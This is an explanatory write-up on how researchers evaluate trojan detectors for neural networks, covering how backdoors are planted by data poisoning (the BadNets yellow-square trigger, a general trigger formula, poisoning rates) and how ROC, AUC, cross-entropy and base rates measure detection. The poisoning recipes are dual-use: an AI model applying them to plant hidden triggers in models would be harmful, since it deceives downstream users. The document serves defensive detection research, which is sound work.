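# Evaluating Trojan Detectors on Pools of Clean and Backdoored Networks

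## Backdoored networks and what a detection experiment measures

A backdoor, or trojan, is hidden behaviour in a neural network that appears only when the input contains a trigger, which is a pattern, phrase or feature that an attacker chose in advance. On all other inputs, a backdoored network works about as well as a clean one. A trojan detector is a program that takes a trained network and returns a score for how likely it is to contain a backdoor. Researchers test a detector by collecting a pool of networks, some clean and some deliberately backdoored, running the detector on each, and measuring how well the scores separate the two groups.

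Backdoors are hard to detect because of how neural networks are built. A network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable parameters, called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the network's outputs match the labels on a set of examples. Nobody writes down rules for the resulting behaviour, so an inspector has none to check for a backdoor.

### How a backdoor gets in

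Attackers usually plant a backdoor by poisoning the training data. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) did this to a network that finds traffic signs in photographs taken from a car and classifies them as stop, speed-limit or warning signs. They copied stop-sign images from a training set of 8,612 images of American signs, pasted a yellow square the size of a Post-it note near the bottom of each sign, and changed the label from "stop" to "speed limit". They then trained the network on the original and altered images together. Training treats all labelled examples alike, so the network learned to label plain stop signs correctly and stop signs with a yellow square as speed limits.

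Here the yellow square is the trigger and "speed limit" is the target label, the output that the attacker wants. The poisoning rate is the share of the training data that the attacker has altered. Two further numbers describe the result:

- **Attack success rate (ASR)** is the share of triggered inputs on which the network does what the attacker wants. For the yellow square it was 90.3%.
- **Clean accuracy** is the network's accuracy on ordinary inputs without the trigger. It was 89.3% on average, against 90.0% for a network trained honestly on the same task.

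Accuracy fell somewhat more on speed-limit signs than on average, from 88.3% to 82.9%, but a buyer without a clean network for comparison would have little reason to be suspicious. Gu and colleagues also stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The backdoored network labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

A higher poisoning rate makes the backdoor more reliable but somewhat reduces accuracy on clean inputs. In a companion experiment on handwritten digits, Gu and colleagues found that 10% was enough. Later attacks have succeeded at far lower rates, and Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) cite some as low as 0.005% in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the final report of the US government's TrojAI research programme. When Majurski, Juba and colleagues (2020) explain the yellow-square attack to a general audience in *Trojan Detection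 Evaluation*, they mention "just a few additional examples", which fits the later figures better than the original ones.

Backdoors differ in ways that affect detection. Some send every triggered input to one target label. Others, known as all-to-all attacks, shift every label, so that a 3 with the trigger is classified as a 4 and a 4 as a 5. An attacker with access to the weights can also insert a backdoor by editing them directly, without changing the training data.

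### Who needs a detector, and what it may use

People who use a network that somebody else trained are at risk. Gu and colleagues describe a customer who sends a network design and a dataset to an outside trainer, receives the weights, and accepts them if accuracy on a private validation set reaches an agreed level. A backdoored network passes this check because the validation set contains no triggers. In the digit experiments with a single target label, the backdoored networks' error on clean images was at most 0.17 percentage points higher than the clean network's.

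A customer who downloads a free network and retrains it for a new task is also at risk from backdoors. Gu and colleagues retrained a backdoored American traffic sign network on clean images of Swedish signs. The retrained network correctly classified 74.9% of Swedish signs without the trigger and 61.6% of those with it.

Such customers rarely see the original training data, so the TrojAI programme concentrated on inspecting finished networks. *The Trojan Detection Challenge* (Mazeika, Hendrycks and colleagues, 2023) defines the task formally. In a collection of pairs (f, y), f is a network and y is 1 if it is backdoored and 0 if it is clean. The task is to construct a detector h that predicts y from f, in practice by returning a score h(f) that should be higher for backdoored networks. The detector may also use clean inputs of the kind the network was meant for, but it never gets the trigger.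 With the trigger, the problem would be easy, since one could stamp it on a few hundred images and measure the ASR.

Studies differ in what else the defender knows. Some detectors need white-box access, meaning access to the weights, while others need only black-box access, meaning the ability to submit inputs and read outputs. In *Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario*, Berta, Danner and colleagues (2026) assume a well-informed defender, a consumer-protection authority that poses as a customer and orders a network from a training company. The authority supplies the data and knows the training recipe, so it can train clean networks for comparison. Good results under those conditions do not carry over to someone who has downloaded a network from a stranger.

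The label y records what the researchers did to the network, which may not match how the network behaves. A network that keeps misclassifying one kind of input may be backdoored or just badly trained. Even a well-trained clean network has adversarial examples, which are inputs that an attacker changes slightly, after the network is trained, to make it give a wrong answer. Reese and colleagues report that false alarms from such behavior in clean networks were a major problem throughout TrojAI. The evaluators tried to limit them by making their networks as accurate and as resistant to adversarial examples as they reasonably could.

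### Three families of detectors

**Trigger inversion** is a search for an input pattern that would act as a trigger. In *Neural Cleanse*, Wang, Yao and colleagues look for the smallest patch that makes the network assign a given label to nearly all clean images, and repeat this for every output label. Every label in a clean network should need a fairly large patch, but the target label in a backdoored network should need a much smaller one, because the trigger already provides a shortcut. Each patch's anomaly index is the distance of its size from the median, divided by the typical deviation. The method marks a network as backdoored if an unusually small patch has an index above 2. The search is slow, taking 14.6 seconds per label, or 5.2 hours in total, on a face-recognition network with 1,283 labels. The method also assumes that most labels are uninfected, which is false in an all-to-all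 attack.

**Weight analysis** examines a network's parameters without running it. *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* (Huster, Lin and colleagues, 2024) reports that the overall size of the weights did no better than chance at identifying backdoored networks in a set of TrojAI image classifiers, although such networks might be expected to have larger weights because they must react strongly to a small trigger. When a standard learning algorithm was given the size of each layer's weights separately, it labelled unseen networks correctly 64% of the time. The weights therefore carry some trace of the poisoning, but nobody has a good explanation of why that trace is there. The paper's full method selects the most informative individual weights and fits a linear classifier to them. A weight-based detector is fast once fitted, but it doesn't produce a trigger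 that a buyer could check.

**Meta-classifiers** are classifiers trained on many labelled networks to tell clean from backdoored ones. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting AI Trojans Using Meta Neural Analysis*, trained 2,048 clean and 2,048 backdoored networks for each task, randomly varying the trigger's shape, position, pattern and target label. They fed each network ten specially optimised inputs and trained a small second network to predict from the outputs whether the first was backdoored. The method requires only black-box access to the network under test, but it involves training thousands of other networks first. Meta-classifiers can also take weights as input, as Huster and colleagues' method does, so this family overlaps with weight analysis.

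### One network, one observation

All three families give one score per network, so each network is one observation in a model-level experiment, where the question is whether a given network is backdoored. A test on 100 networks yields 100 observations, however many images the detector runs through each one. More images may make each score steadier, but they give no information about how the detector would do on other networks.

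Detection experiments can be small. In the first test of Neural Cleanse, Wang and colleagues used large image datasets and networks with up to 2,622 labels, but they tested only six backdoored networks and their clean counterparts. Two of the six were made from the same clean face-recognition network, so the test covered only eleven distinct networks. Every backdoored network had an anomaly index above 3, and every clean one had an index below 2. If they had tested a seventh backdoored network and missed it, the detection rate would have fallen from 100% to 86%. Xu and colleagues could estimate detection rates more reliably because they tested 256 clean networks for each task and 256 backdoored ones for each type of attack.

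A network counts as one observation, however many labels it has. On the face-recognition network with 1,283 labels, Wang and colleagues correctly detected the backdoor, but they flagged 23 innocent labels along with the true target. *CLIP-Inspector* (2026), which presents a trigger-inversion method for networks that match images with text, evaluates network detection and target identification separately. It reports an AUC of 0.973 for telling clean from backdoored networks, using the highest anomaly score in each network, and a different statistic for how well the method identifies the target class. AUC, the area under the ROC curve, is the chance that a random backdoored network scores above a random clean one. Neural Cleanse reached 0.495 on the same networks, about the same as guessing.

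Input-level detection is a different task that often goes by the same name and uses the same statistics. The defender already has a network in service and wants to know whether a particular input contains a trigger. Each input gets a score, and the AUC describes how well the scores separate triggered from ordinary inputs to that one network. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) applies an input-level detector to six backdoored language models and gives a separate AUC for each. Because all six networks are backdoored, these AUCs do not measure how often the method would wrongly flag a clean network, regardless of how many inputs were tested.

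An input-level AUC can be measured without a backdoor. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) reports an AUC of 0.982 for detecting one kind of adversarial example among the inputs to a single clean image classifier. This AUC measures something different from *CLIP-Inspector*'s 0.973, although the two values are close.

Researchers sometimes convert other kinds of detectors into model-level detectors. Xu and colleagues did this with an input-level method and one for finding poisoned training examples, averaging each method's scores over a dataset. Both did poorly on several tasks. Xu and colleagues say the comparison is unfair to methods built for another purpose, so such baselines deserve less weight.

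### True and false positives

To turn scores into decisions, an evaluator picks a threshold and flags every network that scores above it. Suppose a pool holds 50 backdoored and 50 clean networks, and that at some threshold the detector gives these invented results:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Backdoored** | 45 (true positives) | 5 (false negatives) | 50 |
| **Clean** | 10 (false positives) | 40 (true negatives) | 50 |

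The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of backdoored networks that the detector flags, here 45/50 = 0.90. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of clean networks that it flags at the same threshold, here 10/50 = 0.20. Loosening the threshold can raise both rates, so a TPR means little without the corresponding FPR. The ROC curve plots TPR against FPR across all thresholds.

### The steps of an experiment

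Details differ a good deal between studies, but a model-level experiment normally runs in this order.

1. **Build the pool.** Researchers train clean and backdoored networks for the same task and check that each backdoor works. Mazeika and colleagues, for example, required an ASR above 97% in the contest track where participants built their own backdoored networks. A "backdoored" network whose trigger does nothing would count as a miss when the detector passes it.
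2. **Split the pool.** Some networks go into a training set and others into a test set. The split has to be between whole networks, since holding back images while reusing the same networks would test the wrong thing.
3. **Fit or calibrate the detector.** A meta-classifier learns from the labelled training networks. Other methods need only a threshold. Berta and colleagues score a network by its median distance from a few clean reference networks, then choose the threshold that maximises TPR minus FPR on their reference pool, leaving out the network under test. Neural Cleanse comes with its threshold of 2 already fixed.
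4. **Score the test networks.** The detector returns one number for each, without access to the labels or the triggers.
5. **Compute the curve.** The evaluator compares the scores with the true labels and calculates the ROC curve and the AUC.
6. **Repeat.** A different draw of networks would have given a somewhat different AUC. On one set of contest networks, Huster and colleagues therefore ran multiple trials, each with 10% of the labelled networks held out for testing, and averaged the results.

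## ROC curves, AUC and other scores for a detector

Turning a detector's scores into an ROC curve takes a sorted list and some counting. ROC stands for receiver operating characteristic, a name left over from radar engineering in the Second World War. Eight networks are enough to show the whole calculation. Suppose a detector gives them these invented scores:

- Clean networks: 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.6
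- Backdoored networks: 0.4, 0.5, 0.7, 0.9

### Drawing the curve by hand

The ROC curve starts at a threshold above every score, where the detector flags nothing and both rates are 0. The threshold then drops to each score in turn, and the detector flags every network at or above it. There are four networks of each kind, so each newly flagged backdoored network raises the TPR by 0.25 and moves the curve up, while each newly flagged clean network raises the FPR by 0.25 and moves the curve right.

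| Threshold | Newly flagged | FPR | TPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| above 0.9 | none | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | backdoored | 0 | 0.25 |
| 0.7 | backdoored | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.6 | clean | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | backdoored | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 0.4 | backdoored | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| 0.3 | clean | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 0.2 | clean | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | clean | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The curve's height is 0.5 for FPRs from 0 to 0.25 and 1 after that, so the area under it is 0.25 × 0.5 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.875. A perfect detector's curve would go straight up to the top left corner and then across, for an area of 1. Random scores give a curve near the diagonal and an area near 0.5. The area can fall below 0.5, as it did in a 2022 contest, if the detector tends to give clean networks higher scores than backdoored networks.

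### AUC as a count of pairs

Counting pairs gives the same number. Pairing each of the four backdoored networks with each of the four clean ones makes 16 pairs. The backdoored network has the higher score in 14 of them. In the other two, the clean network at 0.6 outscores the backdoored networks at 0.4 and 0.5. The share of correctly ordered pairs is therefore 14/16 = 0.875.

The two calculations agree because each step to the right on the curve corresponds to one clean network, and the curve's height at that step is the share of backdoored networks that score above it. Adding up the columns under the curve is therefore the same as counting correctly ordered pairs.

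Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, explained this to radiologists, who were using ROC curves to compare imaging systems without a clear idea of what the area meant. They showed that it equals a quantity statisticians already knew from the Wilcoxon or Mann-Whitney test. For m backdoored networks with scores b₁ to bₘ, and n clean networks with scores c₁ to cₙ, the formula is

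AUC = (1/mn) × Σᵢ Σⱼ S(bᵢ, cⱼ)

where S is 1 if bᵢ is greater than cⱼ, ½ if they are equal, and 0 if bᵢ is smaller. The formula makes no assumption about how the scores are distributed. It uses only their order, so doubling or squaring every score in the example would leave the AUC at 0.875.

The sixteen pairs are not independent because each network appears in four of them. One unusual network can lower the AUC through several pairs at once, as the clean network with a score of 0.6 did. A confidence interval for the AUC has to account for this overlap.

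### Ties and yes/no outputs

Some detectors return a yes-or-no verdict instead of a graded score. Suppose the detector in the example reported 1 for every network scoring at least 0.5 and 0 for the rest. Three backdoored networks and one clean one would get a 1. Of the 16 pairs, 9 would be in the right order, 1 would be in the wrong order and 6 would be ties, so the AUC would be (9 + 3)/16 = 0.75. Rounding alone would lower the AUC by 0.125.

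How much rounding lowers the AUC depends on the cutoff. A cutoff of 0.4 would have given 0.875 again, because the only error left is the clean network at 0.6, which now ties with all four backdoored networks instead of scoring above two of them. But the developer of a detector has to choose the cutoff without knowing the test networks' labels, and graded scores avoid the need to choose one.

A scale with a few more steps loses much less area. Hanley and McNeil analyzed one reader's ratings of 109 CT images on a five-point scale from "definitely normal" to "definitely abnormal". About a tenth of the 2,958 normal-abnormal pairs were ties. Counting pairs gave an area of 0.893, compared with 0.911 for a smooth curve fitted to the same ratings.

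Coarse outputs were common in the early rounds of TrojAI. Reese and colleagues describe an attempt to combine the better detectors from the third round, in which 17 qualified. On 288 networks, five of the 17 returned three or fewer distinct values, and some of these returned only 0.1 or 0.9. Another nine returned between 5 and 11 values, and the last three returned a different score for every network. By the sixth round, the coarsest of the seven qualifying detectors returned 11 values. When an evaluator compares the AUCs of such a mix of detectors, part of any difference may come from how finely each detector reports its result, and a reader cannot tell how much without the raw scores.

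### Cross-entropy and TrojAI's change of metric

The answers 0.1 and 0.9 look odd as a way to report a verdict, but they made sense under the scoring rule that TrojAI used at the time. The programme asked each detector for a probability that the network was backdoored, and its main metric was cross-entropy:

CE = −(1/N) × Σ [y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p)]

Here N is the number of networks, p is the detector's probability that a network is backdoored, and y is 1 for a backdoored network and 0 for a clean one. For each network, only one of the two terms is nonzero, and it is the logarithm of the probability the detector gave to the correct label. Lower scores are better. A detector that answers 0.5 for every network scores ln 2, or about 0.693.

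The logarithm penalizes confident errors heavily. If a network is clean, an answer of 0.6 adds 0.92 to the sum, 0.9 adds 2.30 and 0.99 adds 4.61. An answer of exactly 1 makes the total infinite. With a simple threshold of 0.5, all four answers would count as the same mistake.

Consider a detector that can only say yes or no and is right 90% of the time on both kinds of network. Its AUC is 0.90 whatever numbers it uses for "yes" and "no", but its cross-entropy varies enormously:

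| Output for "yes" / "no" | Expected cross-entropy | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 / 0.4 | 0.551 | 0.90 |
| 0.9 / 0.1 | 0.325 | 0.90 |
| 0.99 / 0.01 | 0.470 | 0.90 |
| 0.999 / 0.001 | 0.692 | 0.90 |
| 1 / 0 | infinite | 0.90 |

A detector scores best when its stated confidence equals its actual accuracy. At 0.999 the detector does no better than one that always answers 0.5. TrojAI (2020) told participants in an August notice that the success criterion for the first round was a cross-entropy below 0.3465, half of what constant answers of 0.5 would score. The detector in the table would pass with outputs of 0.9 and 0.1 but fail with 0.99 and 0.01.

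According to Reese and colleagues, the early detectors were reasonably accurate but badly calibrated, meaning that their stated probabilities did not match how often they were right, so teams spent a lot of time on calibration. They also learned to clip their outputs, replacing any probability above a ceiling or below a floor with that limit. Clipping can greatly improve the cross-entropy without making the detector any better at telling backdoored networks from clean ones. The programme eventually made AUC its primary metric so that teams would compete on separating the two.

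The choice of metric affected rankings as well as effort. *Cassandra* (2020), which presents an early detector, reproduces results from a preliminary round's leaderboard as of 10 June 2020. Its own entry led on both cross-entropy and AUC. Below it, an entry from the team IceTorch had a better cross-entropy than one from the team UCF-XR (0.2891 against 0.3149) but a worse AUC (0.932 against 0.9575).

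The AUC shown on a leaderboard may also not be a team's best if submissions are selected by cross-entropy. NIST, the US standards agency that hosted the tests, listed only each team's submission with the lowest cross-entropy, along with that submission's AUC. One UCF-XR entry had a cross-entropy of 0.2882 and an AUC of 0.9563, while another had a worse cross-entropy but a slightly higher AUC of 0.9575.

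There is still a good case for cross-entropy. A buyer told that a network has a 70% chance of being backdoored can weigh that against the cost of rejecting it, but only if the probability is calibrated. A detector that gave every clean network 0.500 and every backdoored one 0.501 would have a perfect AUC, yet a buyer with one network to check could not interpret its score. Huster and colleagues report both metrics for their weight-based detector and use cross-entropy to choose its settings, because it reflects calibration as well as separation. They call it a "strictly more difficult" metric, which is true in the sense that a near-zero cross-entropy guarantees a near-perfect ranking, while a perfect ranking guarantees little about the cross-entropy. However, the two metrics can disagree about which of two imperfect detectors is better, as the 2020 leaderboard shows.

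Calibration also needs labelled networks. *TOP* (2021) describes a detector that converts its raw score into a probability by Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve to the scores of a few networks whose status is known. When the curve was fitted on one clean and one backdoored network, the AUC was above 0.8 in every TrojAI round tested. Reaching an undemanding cross-entropy of 0.5 took 4 to 32 networks, depending on the round. A rising curve never changes the order of the scores, so once the fit has the direction right, more labelled networks improve the cross-entropy but don't change the AUC.

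### Curves that cross

An AUC averages over all thresholds, including many that nobody would use. Two detectors can have the same AUC and be useful for quite different purposes. Call the detector from the example Detector A, and suppose that Detector B gives the same eight networks these scores:

- Clean networks: 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.5
- Backdoored networks: 0.3, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9

With detector B, the backdoored network that scores 0.3 ranks below two clean ones, so two pairs are again in the wrong order and the AUC is also 0.875. But B catches three of the four backdoored networks with no false positives, while A catches two. If the user can accept one false positive among the four clean networks, A catches all four backdoored ones and B still catches three. The two curves cross, so the better detector depends on how many false positives the user can accept.

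In practice, the left end of the ROC curve, where the FPR is low, usually matters most. Someone screening thousands of downloaded networks cannot investigate a fifth of them, so a detector's TPR at an FPR of 0.2 or above is of little interest. Yet the AUC takes in the whole FPR range, and 80% of that range is at 0.2 or above. Two measures focus on the low-FPR end.

**Partial AUC** is the area under the curve up to a chosen FPR. Evaluators often divide it by that FPR, so that a perfect detector scores 1. Up to an FPR of 0.25, Detector A scores 0.5 and Detector B scores 0.75. Up to an FPR of 0.5, both score 0.75. Because the result depends on the limit, an evaluator should set the limit before seeing the curves.

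**TPR at a fixed FPR** is the height of the curve at one point. McNeil and Hanley (1984) discuss it in detail as a single index of accuracy for medical tests, along with the FPR at a fixed TPR. It is the easiest of these numbers to explain to a user: "at a setting that wrongly flags 1% of clean networks, this detector catches 60% of backdoored ones."

Both measures are limited by the size of the pool. The FPR moves in steps of one over the number of clean networks. With 50 of them, the smallest FPR above zero is 2%, so a TPR "at 1% FPR" is a TPR at zero false positives, which depends on the score of the single highest-scoring clean network. The 256 clean networks per task that Xu and colleagues tested allow steps of about 0.4%. Resolving an FPR of 0.1% requires at least 1,000 clean networks. Whole-curve AUC uses every network in the pool and depends less on any one of them, which is a practical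 reason researchers with small pools prefer it.

### Choosing a threshold

Drawing an ROC curve doesn't require choosing a threshold, but using a detector does. A common rule is to take the point on the curve that maximises

J = TPR − FPR

which is Youden's J, after the statistician W. J. Youden, who proposed it in 1950 for rating diagnostic tests. On the plot, J is the vertical distance between the curve and the diagonal. It is 0 for a useless detector and 1 for a perfect one. For Detector A the best threshold is 0.4, where J = 1 − 0.25 = 0.75. Berta and colleagues' method of choosing a threshold from their reference pool is this rule. For a detector that only says yes or no, J and AUC carry the same information, because AUC = (1 + J)/2.

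J also lets us compare detectors when a paper gives only counts. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Practical Detection of Trojan Neural Networks*, tested a detector on 85 backdoored and 85 clean image classifiers. For each class, it finds one alteration that works on many images and separate alterations for single images, then measures how similarly the network responds to them. A backdoor should make the responses very similar, because both kinds of alteration exploit the same shortcut. With a threshold of 0.7, the detector flagged 82 of the backdoored networks and one clean one, giving a J of 0.95. On the same networks, they found that Neural Cleanse flagged 48 backdoored and 31 clean ones, giving a J of 0.20.

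The detector's AUC over all 170 networks was 0.99 or higher, but its performance at a given threshold could be much lower than that suggests. Wang, Zhang and colleagues report that any threshold from 0.54 to 0.896 would catch more than 76.5% of the backdoored networks and clear more than 82% of the clean ones. These minimums are well below the results at a threshold of 0.7. A buyer would have had to choose a threshold without seeing these scores, so a maximum J calculated on the test networks overstates the performance to expect. It assumes the user happens to choose the best threshold for those networks.

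### Base rates

Neither the TPR nor the FPR gives the probability that a buyer most wants to know, which is how likely a flagged network is to be backdoored. This is the detector's precision, and it depends on the base rate, the share of backdoored networks among those the buyer checks. If the base rate is π, then

precision = π × TPR / (π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR)

Take a detector with a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.05. In a balanced pool π is 0.5, and the precision is 0.90/0.95, so about 95% of flags are right. Now suppose that one network in 1,000 is backdoored and a company screens 100,000 of them:

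| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Backdoored** | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| **Clean** | 4,995 | 94,905 | 99,900 |

Only 90 of the 5,085 flags are right, or about 1.8%. The detector and its ROC curve are unchanged, but there are so many clean networks that the 5% flagged by mistake far outnumber the backdoored networks it catches. For half of the flags to be right at this base rate, the FPR would have to fall to about 0.09%, which few pools are large enough to measure.

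The rate of one in 1,000 is an assumption chosen to show the effect, but a base rate of one half, which many test pools have, would be extraordinarily high for networks on a public website. Even with a precision of 1.8%, a detector could be useful as a quick first screen, followed by a slower inspection of the 5% of networks that it flags. A flagged network is about 18 times as likely to have a backdoor as it was before the test, and only about one in 9,500 unflagged networks has one.

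The base rate also affects what maximising J implies, because J gives equal weight to the share of backdoored networks missed and the share of clean networks flagged. Maximising it means treating a missed backdoor as equally bad as a false alarm in a balanced pool, but 999 times as bad when one network in 1,000 is backdoored. That might suit someone buying a network for a self-driving car, but a buyer with less at stake would do better with a stricter threshold. A setting with a TPR of 0.60 and an FPR of 0.001, if one were available, would have a J of only 0.60, against 0.85 for the original setting, but about 38% of its flags would be right at this base rate.

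Calibrated probabilities have the same problem. If a detector is calibrated on a balanced pool, an output of 0.9 means odds of nine to one that a network from that pool is backdoored. Where only one network in 1,000 is backdoored, the same evidence gives a probability of about 0.9%. Even if a detector has a good cross-entropy on a balanced pool, a buyer has to estimate the real base rate and correct the detector's probabilities for it before using them.

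### Precision-recall curves

A precision-recall curve plots precision against TPR, here called recall, as the threshold moves. One way to calculate the area under it is to set the threshold at each backdoored network's score in turn and average the precisions. For Detector A these are 1, 1, 3/4 and 4/5, which average 0.89. For Detector B they are 1, 1, 1 and 4/6, which average 0.92. Random scores give an area close to the share of backdoored networks in the pool, so readers need to know that share to interpret the area.

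In 2020, Wang, Zhang and colleagues tested two detectors on a deliberately unbalanced pool of 55 networks, 5 of them backdoored. One was the detector described above, and the other needs only random noise instead of real images. Both had an average ROC AUC of 0.99. Their precision-recall areas were 0.97 and 0.96, compared with about 0.09 for random scores. These results were encouraging for their time, but five backdoored networks are too few to separate detectors with similar scores. If one clean network ranks just above the lowest-scoring backdoored network and the rest are ranked correctly, the precision-recall area falls from 1 to 0.97. The base rate of 9% was also about 90 times the one in the screening example.

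Machine-learning papers often advise using the precision-recall area whenever one class is rare. McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, argue that this advice is wrong as a general rule. They prove that both areas can be written as averages over the positive cases, here the backdoored networks. The ROC AUC is 1 minus the plain average of the FPRs obtained by setting the threshold at each backdoored network's score in turn. For Detector A these FPRs are 0, 0, 0.25 and 0.25, which average 0.125 and again give an AUC of 0.875. The precision-recall area uses the same FPRs but first divides each by the share of all networks flagged at that threshold, so a false positive near the top of the ranking, where the detector has flagged few networks, counts for much more.

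ROC AUC and precision-recall area can differ a lot. Suppose a pool has 5 backdoored and 50 clean networks, and a detector gives one clean network the highest score but ranks the backdoored networks above all the other clean ones. Five of the 250 pairs of a backdoored and a clean network are in the wrong order, so the ROC AUC is 0.98, but the precision-recall area is only 0.71. If the detector instead ranks four backdoored networks first and the fifth after five clean ones, five pairs are still in the wrong order and the ROC AUC is still 0.98, but the precision-recall area is 0.90.

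On this account, the choice between the two areas should depend on which mistakes matter, not on how rare backdoors are. The precision-recall area suits a team that can inspect only the ten most suspicious networks, because that team should care most about false positives among the top scores. A buyer for whom a missed backdoor would be a disaster should care more about backdoored networks with low scores, which the precision-recall area gives less weight. McDermott and colleagues also show that this area can favour improvements in whichever subgroup has more positives. If a pool mixes network designs and backdoors are more common in some of them, the precision-recall area might reward a detector for doing well on just those designs.

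The area under a precision-recall curve depends on the proportion of backdoored networks in the pool, or base rate. The TPR and FPR at a stated threshold are easier to apply to other pools, because readers can use them to calculate precision for their own base rate, provided the networks they are checking resemble those in the original pool.

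## Experiments on pools of networks trained by the researchers

In many published experiments, the team that designs the detector also trains the networks used to test it. The team then knows which networks have backdoors, what the triggers are and how each network was trained. It can also change one thing at a time, such as the share of poisoned data, and see how the detector's scores change.

### How a team builds a pool

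The usual procedure is:

1. Choose a task and an architecture, meaning the number, type and arrangement of a network's layers.
2. For each backdoored network, draw the trigger, its size and placement, the target label and the poisoning rate at random from preset ranges.
3. Train the network on the poisoned data.
4. Discard it if the backdoor doesn't work or if accuracy on ordinary inputs is poor.
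5. Train clean networks by the same recipe, leaving out only the poison.
6. Keep equal numbers of both kinds, so that guessing gives an accuracy of 50%.

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift*, built a pool in this way for object detection, in which a network draws a box around each object in a photograph and names it. They used two collections of everyday photographs, PASCAL VOC (20 object classes) and MS-COCO (80), and two architectures, YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN. For each of the four combinations of collection and architecture, they planted three kinds of backdoor, in which the trigger makes the network either mislabel objects as a target class, miss them, or report objects that do not exist. All three attacks affect the whole scene, not just the object nearest the trigger.

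To filter out failed attacks, the researchers kept a backdoored network only if its mean average precision (mAP) was above 0.6 on ordinary images and below 0.05 on images with the trigger. mAP is a score from 0 to 1 for finding the right objects in the right places. For each combination, they kept 18 backdoored networks per attack and trained 18 clean ones with random seeds, batch sizes and learning rates. The seed determines the random choices in training, including the starting weights, and the learning rate sets the size of each adjustment to the weights. The pool has 4 × (3 + 1) × 18 = 288 networks, of which 216 are backdoored and 72 are clean. The three attacks in each combination are compared with the same 18 clean networks, so each of the 12 comparisons has 18 backdoored networks and 18 clean ones.

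Their detector, DistScan, examines the candidate boxes that an object detection network proposes before it removes duplicates, a step called non-maximum suppression (the "NMS" of the title). DistScan runs the network on clean images, counts how often each class appears among the candidates, and compares these frequencies with those in the training data. The score is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. The idea is that poisoning biases the candidates towards or away from certain classes even when no trigger is present.

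DistScan's accuracy on this pool averaged 97.0% over the 12 comparisons, and it separated the clean and backdoored networks perfectly in six of them. The lowest AUC was 0.91, for Faster R-CNN networks trained on MS-COCO to report nonexistent objects. In that comparison, DistScan detected 15 of the 18 backdoored networks with no false positives.

The 97.0% is probably optimistic, for two reasons. First, Wang, Zhao and colleagues chose the threshold that gave the highest accuracy on the networks under test. The threshold also seems to have varied with the attack, since the same 18 clean YOLOv5 networks produced a false positive in one comparison and none in the other two. A buyer would not know the attack or the best threshold. Second, the researchers compared detector settings on the same pool, and some settings greatly affected accuracy. For Faster R-CNN on MS-COCO, accuracy was 95.4% when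 DistScan ignored candidates with a confidence below 0.0005, but 67.6% when the cutoff was 0.001.

The researchers then tested DistScan on 360 more networks, covering 18 new settings with other attacks and architectures. The mean AUC was 0.87, compared with about 0.97 on the main pool. The lower figure is a better guide to how the detector would perform on an unfamiliar network. DistScan still outperformed two earlier methods, which averaged 0.73 and 0.58.

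Those two methods, ODSCAN and MIA, did very badly on the main pool. ODSCAN, which uses trigger inversion, flagged no networks, so its accuracy was 50% in every comparison. It looks for a solid-coloured patch that turns one class into another, and the attacks in this pool do not work that way. MIA looks for disagreement between two parts of a Faster R-CNN network. In two comparisons its AUC was 0.00, which means every clean network scored higher than every backdoored one. Reversing the scores would have separated the groups perfectly, but a user would need labelled networks to know to do that. These results show that both methods fail on scene-wide attacks, but they give little evidence of how well the methods detect the attacks they were designed for.

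### Jumbo learning

Xu and colleagues introduced the practice of drawing attacks at random to train their meta-classifier, MNTD (Meta Neural Trojan Detection). A meta-classifier learns from examples of backdoored networks, but a defender doesn't know which trigger an attacker will use. The researchers therefore trained MNTD on networks with a wide random mix of backdoors, a method they called jumbo learning.

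They described all the attacks in the mix with one formula. If x is an ordinary input, the triggered version is

x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · ((1 − α)t + αx)

Here m is a mask that equals 1 where the trigger goes and 0 elsewhere, t is the trigger pattern, and α is the trigger's transparency. With α = 0, the trigger replaces part of the input, like the yellow square on a stop sign. With α = 0.9 and a mask that covers the whole image, the trigger is a faint overlay. A pixel with brightness 0.5 under a pattern value of 1 then becomes 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55.

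For each backdoored network, a program randomly drew m, t, α, the target label and a poisoning rate between 5% and 50%. For images, small triggers were squares two to five pixels wide at a random position, and about one trigger in five covered the whole input. The meta-classifier for each task was trained on 4,096 "shadow networks", half of them backdoored. Another 256 clean and 256 backdoored shadow networks were used for validation, and each test used 512 "target networks".

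Xu and colleagues trained the defender's shadow networks on only 2% of the available training data and the attacker's target networks on a separate 50%. They also allowed no attack setting to appear in both sets. With so little data, the shadow networks were much less accurate. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, clean shadow networks averaged 39% accuracy and clean target networks 61%. The meta-classifier still worked on the more accurate target networks.

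The mean AUC was 0.97 over nine combinations of task and attack, which included images, speech, electricity records and film reviews. The lowest was 0.89, for film reviews. A version trained only on clean shadow networks was far less reliable, with an AUC above 0.99 in one electricity test but no better than chance on film reviews and on digits with a faint overlay. Training on backdoored networks as well therefore helped a great deal, even though their triggers differed from those in the test.

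However, the shadow and target triggers came from overlapping ranges; for instance, both included small squares of random pixels and faint overlays. The 0.97 is therefore an estimate of performance on new examples of familiar kinds of attack.

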